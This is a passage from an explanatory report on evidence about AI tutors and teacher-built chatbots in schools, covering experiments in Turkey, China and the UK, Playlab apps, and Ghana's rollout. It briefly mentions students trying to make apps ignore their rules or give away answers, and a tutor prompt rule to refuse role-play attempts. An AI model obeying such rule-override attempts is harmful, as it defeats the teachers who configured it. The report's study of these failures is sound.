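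Sequeira's list of places with local restrictions doesn't include North Carolina. The dispute in Raleigh over Khanmigo was much more about money, competitive bidding and evidence than about whether children should use AI at all. Schools in the region are adopting AI to different degrees and at different speeds. Alpha Raleigh, a private school, has made AI tutors central to its teaching, while Charleston, in South Carolina, is giving teachers MagicSchool first and may offer it to students later, according to Tech Policy Press' *In the US, Caution Rules on AI Ahead of K12 School Year*.

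North Carolina's school boards could soon hear this argument as they prepare the AI policies due by the end of June 2027. In August 2026, only 41.6% of districts had their own AI guidelines. New York's advisory coalition is due to report in April 2027, and the Los Angeles committee's last scheduled meeting is that month. North Carolina's boards should then have about two months to study both cities' recommendations.

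## What the evidence says about learning and about building

People disagree about whether schools should build AI tools, buy them or keep them out of class, partly because they disagree about whether students learn more with AI, whether building an app teaches people about AI, and whether the tools teachers make are good enough for students. More than a dozen experiments now bear on learning with AI, but there is much less evidence on what people learn by building.

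### Two chatbots in a Turkish high school

In fall 2023, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran a widely discussed experiment with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 math classes, grades 9 to 11, at a large high school in Turkey. They reported it in *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, which the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* published in 2025 as *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*.

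The school held four 90-minute sessions for each class. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, students practiced on their own, and then they took an exam without books or laptops. Every exam problem closely resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three conditions, which differed only during practice. One group had only their notes and textbook. The other two groups also had a chatbot, either GPT Base, which was plain and much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which had the same interface but much longer instructions. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4, a model from 2023.

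The main analysis covers 839 students and leaves out honors classes, because the school doesn't fill those at random. The table gives average scores out of 100. Each chatbot group's score is the textbook group's average plus that chatbot's estimated effect.

| Students practiced with | Practice | Exam without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook only | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

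Students with GPT Base scored 48% higher than the textbook group in practice but 17% lower on the exam. GPT Tutor, which had better instructions, more than doubled practice scores and avoided the harm to exam scores, but it didn't measurably improve them. A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have overestimated how much students learned from either tool.

### What the better instructions contained

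GPT Base's instructions were a few sentences long. They included the problem and told the model to tutor the student through it and to follow the student's instructions carefully. The most common student message was "What is the answer?", which was therefore an instruction for the model to follow.

GPT Tutor's instructions are much like what a careful teacher might write on Playlab. The model was to ask for the student's work and see some of it before helping. It should give as little information as possible at first, and more if the student was still struggling. If a step was wrong, it should point to that step and explain the mistake. If an answer was correct, it should confirm it but ask the student to explain it. It should never give the full solution, and should ignore attempts to make it play a role or drop its rules.

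The revised fractions helper has several of the same rules. But it has a single set of instructions for all the problems a student might bring, while GPT Tutor had a separate set for each of the 57 practice problems. In one problem, students had to find the line through (−2, 3) parallel to 2x − 3y + 5 = 0. The instructions for that problem gave the model the answer, 2x − 3y + 13 = 0, and the four steps to reach it. They also described a mistake a student might make, taking the slope to be 2 instead of 2/3, and included a suggested reply.

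This took a lot of expert work. A former head of the school's math department led the writing of the problems, solutions and common mistakes, and a former teacher at the school helped as a paid assistant. The researchers designed the template around this material. Even so, the published example prompt gives the student's topic as "properties of conditional proposition", a topic in logic unrelated to parallel lines. It looks like a leftover from another problem. A teacher who remixes a colleague's app could easily make the same mistake.

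The instructions combined a rule against giving answers with teachers' notes, so the experiment can't show which part prevented the harm. A teacher who copies only the rule may get a weaker result.

#### Does an experiment with GPT-4 still count?

GPT-4 was bad at this math. When the researchers asked GPT Base for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Students may therefore have scored lower on the exam because the chatbot taught them wrong methods.

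Bastani and colleagues found little evidence that GPT Base's errors harmed students' learning. Its errors in logic lowered students' practice scores, but students did no worse on the matching exam problems than on others. Students also seemed no better at catching its arithmetic mistakes than its logical ones, though they knew arithmetic fairly well. The more likely explanation is that they copied what the chatbot gave them.

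A current model would solve nearly all of these problems, which would raise practice scores further but also make copying its answers more rewarding. There is therefore no good reason to expect the harm from a plain chatbot to disappear. Better models do make the worked solution in GPT Tutor's instructions less necessary, because they can find the slope of a line without it. The list of common mistakes is still useful, because a model may lack information about what a particular teacher's students usually get wrong.

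*Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, which pools earlier studies, found no significant difference in learning between model versions, although GPT-4 reasons better than GPT-3.5. This mildly supports taking older experiments seriously, but both models are now far behind the ones Playlab offers.

### When students keep what they learned

Other experiments have found gains that outlast access to the AI. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) studied 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College. Each student had up to 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. Half the lab sessions allowed AI, with a ChatGPT account already open on the computer, and the other half prohibited it.

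On a test without AI right afterward, students who had been allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others, who averaged 56.3%. That difference, 0.28 standard deviations, would move a student from the middle of the group to about the 61st percentile. A week later, the students who had been allowed AI were still 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), though this result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

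The first test had only five questions, so the average gain was about a third of a question. Some students admitted breaking the rules, and excluding those students cuts the effect to 0.15 standard deviations. The later test is more convincing in this respect because nobody broke the rules.

How students used ChatGPT seemed to matter. Most asked it to explain things, but about 9% of those who used it had it do the work for them. Those students' essays were far better than the control group's that day but no better a week later, when they had to write alone. That fits the Turkish result. But the group was only six or seven students, and they chose to use AI that way, so they may have differed from the rest to begin with.

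Contractor and Reyes also pooled 14 other studies and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.08 to 0.29. They cite a gain of 0.29 from structured tutoring by people. AI has helped on average in experiments, so Mayor Mamdani can't base his doubts about the evidence on a lack of positive results, but he can base them on the kinds of students and tools studied. The research includes after-school English sessions in Nigeria, where teachers guided students through Microsoft's Copilot, and a math platform where students could get AI help only after trying a problem. An average across such different arrangements doesn't show whether a district's own app will help 12-year-olds.

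### An AI tutor with a person checking every message

The closest experiment to a school math tutor took place in five British secondary schools in May and June 2025. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), by Google's LearnLM team and the math platform Eedi, followed 165 students aged 13 to 15. When a student got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform gave help. Some students got a prewritten hint. Others chatted with a human tutor or with LearnLM, a Google model adapted for teaching. A human tutor checked each of LearnLM's messages before the student saw it.

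The tutors approved 76.4% of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged or with trivial edits, such as deleting an emoji. A later review of the drafts they had changed found five factual errors. After help from LearnLM, 93.0% of students got the same question right on a second try, compared with 91.2% after a human tutor and 65.4% after a hint.

The first question in the next unit was a better test of learning, because students had to answer it without help. Students tutored by LearnLM got it right 66.2% of the time, compared with 60.7% for those with human tutors and 56.2% for those given hints. LearnLM's advantage over hints is fairly clear, but its advantage over human tutors could plausibly be anywhere from −1.4 to 12.4 percentage points, so it may not exist.

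This is encouraging for AI tutoring, though both organizations have an interest in positive results. But the experiment didn't test LearnLM alone, because tutors could change its drafts. They most often did so to fix the pacing, when LearnLM kept asking thoughtful questions after a student had understood the point or lost patience. A teacher can't catch that in every conversation when 25 students are using her app at once, or when they're using it for homework.

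### What happened when students chose for themselves

Short experiments provide little evidence about the effects of doing homework with a chatbot for years. For *The Generative AI Learning Penalty*, Strömberg, Lei and Wu (2026) followed 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 in a county in central China. The data cover up to 30 months, during which the share of students using AI rose from almost zero to about 80%. Most used general chatbots such as Doubao and DeepSeek.

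The researchers compared changes in students' scores after they started using AI with changes among students who never used it. After six months, AI users' homework scores were 18% higher and they finished an assignment in 45 minutes, down from 64, but their monthly exam scores were 20% lower. Scores fell by 24% on high school entrance exams and 18% on college entrance exams. The full drop took about two years to appear, so a trial that lasts a few weeks would miss most of it.

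About 81% of the AI users scored high on their homework and finished it faster than the fastest students without AI, which suggests that they were having the AI do the work. Users who spent as long on homework as everyone else had only small losses.

These numbers are alarming, but there are reasons to doubt their size. Monthly exam scores fell by about 0.7 standard deviations in a single subject, enough to move an average student down to roughly the 24th percentile, while the Turkish exam loss was only about 0.2. Nobody assigned the Chinese students to use AI, so some may have started just as they were losing interest in school, and part of the drop would then be due to that rather than to AI. Students also reported their own start dates, although teachers asked them to check the registration dates in their apps.

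The direction of the result is easier to believe because it matches the experiment in Turkey. Students in the lower grades also lost more than older ones, which gives some support to cities that restrict AI mainly for younger students. But much of the loss came through homework students did with tools they had found themselves, and a classroom ban wouldn't stop that.

### Students are poor judges of their own learning

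Programs that teach people to build AI tools often rely on surveys of participants, but the learning experiments give good reasons to distrust such surveys. In Turkey, students who used GPT Base did worse on the exam but didn't think they had. Students who used GPT Tutor thought they had done significantly better than they would have without it, but they hadn't. At Middlebury, by contrast, students with AI learned more than the control group but rated their own knowledge no higher.

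A workshop survey can show that people enjoyed building an app or feel more confident, but finding out whether they understand AI better requires giving them a task they could fail.

### Does building an app teach people about AI?

*Misalignment Between Educators' Testing and End Users' Behavior* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of this, and it used Playlab itself. It examined 214 apps by 87 college educators who had taken AI for Learning, an online course that takes about four hours a week for nine weeks. By the time they built their apps, the educators had studied AI's limits, how to write instructions and how to judge a model's replies. The researchers used the educators' instructions and more than 17,000 messages from February 2025 to July 2026 to see what the educators did. An AI model classified the messages, and people checked a sample.

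The educators were good at describing what they wanted. Except in 27 apps whose makers had never edited the starter template, the instructions always gave the app a clear job, such as tutoring or drafting materials. The educators were less thorough about what could go wrong.

| The instructions included | Share of 187 apps |
|---|---|
| At least one limit on the app | 71.1% |
| A rule against giving direct answers | 32.6% |
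| Some recognition that the model may invent facts | 9.6% |
| Anything about confidentiality | 1.6% |

Leaving something out of an app doesn't prove that its maker didn't know about it. An app that answers questions about a syllabus should give direct answers, and its maker may know that models invent facts but not think of a useful rule about it. Still, these people had just taken a course on AI's limits, and 18% of their apps addressed neither limits nor ethics.

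The template strongly influenced the apps. It had sections for the app's role, its users and the steps it should follow, and nearly nine in ten apps covered each of these. It also came with the line "Provide clear and concise responses", which most people who didn't write their own style instructions left unchanged. The course taught participants to ask a model to reason step by step, but the template had no section for this, and only 2% of apps included that instruction. Many current models reason that way without being asked, so this omission may not matter much. If people fill in the sections a template provides, Playlab could improve many apps by adding the question "What should the app do when a student asks for the answer?"

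Testing was the weakest skill. Makers repeatedly tested and revised only 14% of apps. The typical educator had three test conversations. Of the apps that makers tested, 61% were tested on only one day.

The study has no test from before the course, so it can't show how much anyone improved. It also has no comparison group that spent the same hours learning about AI without building anything. It does show that people can take a substantial course, build a working app, and still not test it well. The North Carolina teachers may do better with a facilitator in the room, but completing an app by the end of a workshop wouldn't prove that they had.

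#### Schoolteachers and their students

Evidence from schoolteachers is weaker. *A Guiding Framework for K-12 Teachers in Creating AI-powered Learning Technologies* (2026) reports on a workshop on "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and an AI writes the code. Beforehand, the teachers knew of AI tools but had little practical knowledge of how to teach with them. Afterward, they reported a better grasp of what AI can and can't do, and their views on teaching and ethics were more developed.

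The researchers reached these findings by sorting what teachers said into themes. That is a reasonable way to learn how a workshop changed people's thinking, but it doesn't measure whether they would now spot a false answer. Xiao and colleagues cite research in which people's ratings of their own AI skills were only weakly related to their actual skills.

Neither study included students as builders, so the claim that building teaches children about AI still rests mostly on teachers' impressions, like those from the Denver civics class. A school could test it without much difficulty. Before and after a project, it could give students a chatbot conversation containing an invented fact and a leaked answer, and ask them what went wrong and how they would fix it. Another class could spend the same time studying AI without making an app. If both classes improved equally, the school couldn't say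 that building was a better way to learn about AI, though it might still be worth doing for the enjoyment or the product.

### How teachers' apps behave with real users

Of the 214 apps in the Playlab study, 36 reached their intended users, mostly college students and staff, who had 902 conversations with them. About 75% of the apps' replies followed the instructions. The rest included both failures and replies that the researchers classed as neither successes nor failures.

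The makers had already tried 91% of the kinds of legitimate request that users later made, but only 26% of the kinds of misuse, such as asking for answers, getting the app to write an assignment or trying to get it to ignore its rules. Users tried to get answers from eight apps, and the makers of only two had tested for that.

Giving away answers accounted for 38% of the failures with real users but only 4% of the failures makers saw in their own tests. In 92% of those cases, the app's instructions already prohibited direct answers. The fractions helper's first version failed in this way, so its problem seems typical. Teachers tend to act like cooperative students when they test an app.

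Apps whose makers had run more test conversations failed about as often as the others. With only 36 apps, the study could have missed a modest benefit, but Xiao and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that ten polite questions don't reveal how an app responds to someone trying to avoid work. They recommend at least one test conversation for each kind of misuse that past users have attempted, which a teacher could do in half an hour.

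Playlab could make building apps easier. According to the study, the platform keeps no accessible history of changes to an app's instructions, so a teacher who edits a rule and makes things worse can't go back to the old version unless she saved a copy. The researchers also came across timeouts and hidden messages that had never appeared while makers were testing, and that no instructions would have prevented.

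All of these users were adults. Middle school students might try to get answers more often, or they might be worse at getting them. The evidence from schools comes from a different platform.

#### Teachers' chatbots in school classrooms

In *Teacher-Authored Prompts for Configuring Student-AI Dialogue* (2026), Liu, Sun and colleagues studied a tool called Colleague AI in spring 2025. Sixteen teachers used it in 39 classrooms, and 878 students had 1,479 conversations with chatbots that followed their teachers' instructions. Two of the six researchers work for the company that makes Colleague AI.

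The chatbots mostly kept students on task. The researchers judged 71% of conversations to be fully on track, and fewer than 1% went substantially off it. But in 38% of conversations, students worked at a lower level of thinking than their teacher had aimed for. The researchers measured this with a four-level scale called Depth of Knowledge, which runs from recalling a fact at level 1 to extended reasoning at level 4. When the teacher aimed for level 3, where students have to reason strategically and justify their answers, students fell short nearly half the time.

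For example, a history teacher might want students to decide which of two accounts of a strike is more reliable and defend their choice. If the chatbot accepts "the first one, because it has more details" and moves on, the student has stayed on topic but done very little. Teachers could partly prevent this by telling the chatbot what counts as finished, such as two pieces of evidence and a reply to an objection. Instructions that clearly defined this narrowed the gap by 0.22 of a level.

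A rule against direct answers lowered the share of cases in which the AI gave a final answer by 8.5 percentage points. The rule is worth writing, but it doesn't always stop the AI from giving the answer. These chatbots also had general tutoring instructions written by education researchers, in addition to the teacher's own text. The study measured only conversations, so it doesn't show whether students remembered anything the next day.

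Teacher-made tools are good enough for many ordinary tasks, particularly when a teacher is present and a weak reply does little harm. But the evidence doesn't support trusting them to withhold answers during unsupervised homework, at least when the tools have had only the kind of testing most makers do.

### Minecraft and the limits of a first draft

Many teachers will never write instructions for an app, but they will ask a chatbot for materials and adapt them. Candace Walkington of Southern Methodist University and colleagues studied seven middle school math teachers, with a total of 521 students, who used ChatGPT to rewrite problems around students' interests. Aniefuna reported on the study for EdSurge in November 2026 in *What Happens When AI Suggests Minecraft for a Lesson on Circles?*

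Minecraft is a game in which everything is made of square blocks, so ChatGPT's suggestion was a poor fit for a lesson on radius and diameter. A teacher who had never seen the game might have handed out a worksheet that confused everyone, while one who knows it would see the problem at once and might even turn it into a good lesson. Players build rough circles out of blocks, and if students measure along the stepped edge of one that is 20 blocks across, they get 80, while the formula for a circle gives about 63. The students could then work out why the two numbers differ.

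The teachers also found that a problem about video games in general didn't engage students much, because they wanted a particular game or character. Teachers used ChatGPT to fill gaps in their own knowledge, such as whether kids still like Takis, a brand of spicy chips, and then spent extra time adapting what it produced. Walkington wouldn't say whether this is generally worth it. The study helps show how teachers correct AI's output, but seven teachers are too few to show how often it needs correcting, and Aniefuna doesn't report whether students learned more math.

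#### A trial of AI for teachers

A much larger trial suggests that the adapting matters. In *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, Sungu, Lira and Duckworth gave some teachers in a chain of Turkish middle and high schools an AI tool for preparing lessons, while the others worked as usual. According to Kirschner's *Efficient ≠ Good*, the tool used GPT-4o, and the analysis covered 193 teachers and 2,816 students in 14 schools.

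Over ten weeks, teachers used the tool mainly for lecture notes, assignments and exams. Their students' interest in the subject for its own sake fell by 0.11 standard deviations, and the students rated the courses as less enjoyable and less important. Average achievement didn't change, but where a teacher's students had been getting lower marks before the trial, the tool reduced their achievement and confidence.

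Sungu suspects that stronger teachers revise what the AI gives them and weaker ones use it as it is. But the researchers didn't observe classes or examine the materials, according to FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. The control group could also use other AI tools, so the trial compares having this tool with whatever teachers would have done without it. The effect of using AI rather than none could be larger.

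This is awkward for both positions that favor AI. A state that buys a finished planning tool for every teacher may help its weaker teachers least. A lesson-planning app that one teacher builds for 29 colleagues has the same problem, because they may use its drafts without much thought. Sungu, who uses AI to make games and polls for his own university classes, says "It's not a time saver" because he spends so long correcting them.

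Some teachers already worry about this. For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 teachers in a large US district that had encouraged staff to use MagicSchool since 2023. The teachers welcomed help with routine work and burnout, but feared losing something when they handed over the parts of teaching that involve thinking or knowing their students. The teachers had volunteered, and the interviews can't establish how common these views are, but they do make Sungu's explanation more plausible.

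#### Designing with teachers

Teachers can also shape a tool without building and maintaining it. For *Co-designing Large Language Model Tools for Project-Based Learning with K-12 Educators*, Ravi, Lin and colleagues (2025) first interviewed 11 teachers who had a lot of experience with long student projects, spending an hour or more with each. They then ran two online workshops where teachers listed their problems and described the tools they wanted. A second study brought in teachers with less experience.

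The teachers wanted AI to take over routine tasks and help them improve, but not to replace them. The work produced screen sketches and design guidelines, but no finished tool to try on students. The approach is promising because it uses what teachers know and leaves the testing to people who have time for it. GPT Tutor was developed in a similar way, with teachers supplying the common mistakes and researchers writing the template. But this approach is slower than using Playlab, where all 11 teachers could have had working apps within the roughly ten hours each of them gave.

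### Playlab in Ghana

Playlab works on a far larger scale in Ghana than in any US program it has described in detail. Ghana introduced a new senior high school curriculum in October 2024 and had to prepare 68,000 teachers to use it. *Ghana Charts a Bold Path for Ethical AI in Education* (Asamoah, 2025) reports that in July 2025, 29 staff from the national curriculum council learned to build an app for each subject, and 71 teachers tried the apps. That October, the education ministry began offering them to all 712 senior high schools. Teachers use the apps in weekly 90-minute meetings that the schools have held since 2023.

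Ghana reviews apps more carefully than most US districts are likely to. Reviewers first check accuracy, then curriculum writers judge the teaching, teachers in pilot schools try the app, and selected schools in different regions test whether it runs reliably. But an app only has to be 80% accurate over 20 consecutive tests. If that means 16 correct replies out of 20, an app that is right 70% of the time would pass about one time in four.

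Asamoah reports that 95% of the pilot teachers surveyed planned lessons significantly faster, 93% meant to continue and 99% found no errors. Teachers may have found no errors because the apps were excellent, or because those new to the curriculum didn't notice the mistakes. Survey responses alone can't show which, so someone would have to check a sample of the lesson plans against the curriculum.

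#### Claims of better teaching

AWS, the Amazon business that hosts Playlab, has published more impressive numbers from Ghana. The share of teachers there who used varied methods to encourage participation and critical thinking rose from 6.8% in 2022 to 31.4% in 2025. The share using methods that suited students' age and grade rose from 31.3% to 65.4%.

These figures are poor evidence for Playlab, though they describe teaching, which is more informative than a count of users. The apps reached schools nationally only in October 2025, so they were available for at most the last three months of the period. The weekly meetings began in 2023 and the new curriculum in 2024, and either could explain the improvement. There was no comparison group of schools without the apps. The latest survey came from T-TEL, the Ghanaian nonprofit that leads the rollout. BusinessGhana's *MoE Leads Responsible AI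 Integration* reports that AWS and Anthropic help pay for the AI.

An opinion article, Graphic Online's *Ghana, AI*, cites but doesn't name a third-party study in which 77% of teachers had adopted the apps and more than half used them several times a week. If the figure is right, adoption in Ghana was much higher than in many US schools that tried Khanmigo, probably because teachers use the apps in meetings they already attend. The writer, who invests in education technology and admires the program, still argues that Ghana should require someone independent to measure what students learn before it funds more.

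That measurement doesn't seem to exist yet. In his 2026 slides, Etxeandia lists the results of the Ghana project as "Currently testing!" He also reports 910,000 Playlab users in all, so the organization has plenty of people whose learning it could study.

Ghana is also a doubtful precedent for what North Carolina is trying. A small group of curriculum specialists built the apps there, and the ministry supplied them to everyone else. That is much closer to the legislature's plan for MagicSchool and Khanmigo, except that Ghana's government wrote the tools' instructions and can change them. Ghana's experience suggests that a state education department could use Playlab to make a few good apps centrally, but it offers very little evidence on whether thousands of teachers and students should each make their own.

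### The pilot that includes KIPP North Carolina

The math pilot by Leading Educators and Playlab could eventually produce stronger evidence, some of it from North Carolina. So far there are only plans. The randomized comparisons are due to run for two years from early 2026, so full results may not appear until 2028.

The pilot's results may be worth waiting for, because the pilot addresses a weakness found in the trial of Turkish teachers, who received a tool and largely decided for themselves how to use it. Teachers in the pilot are to use AI within coaching and lesson preparation for their existing curriculum, so someone should be there to notice when a teacher accepts a bad draft. The average result in Turkey hid the losses that Sungu and colleagues found, and an average alone could do the same here. If Leading Educators reports results separately for stronger and weaker teachers, districts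 could see whether the added support prevents such losses.
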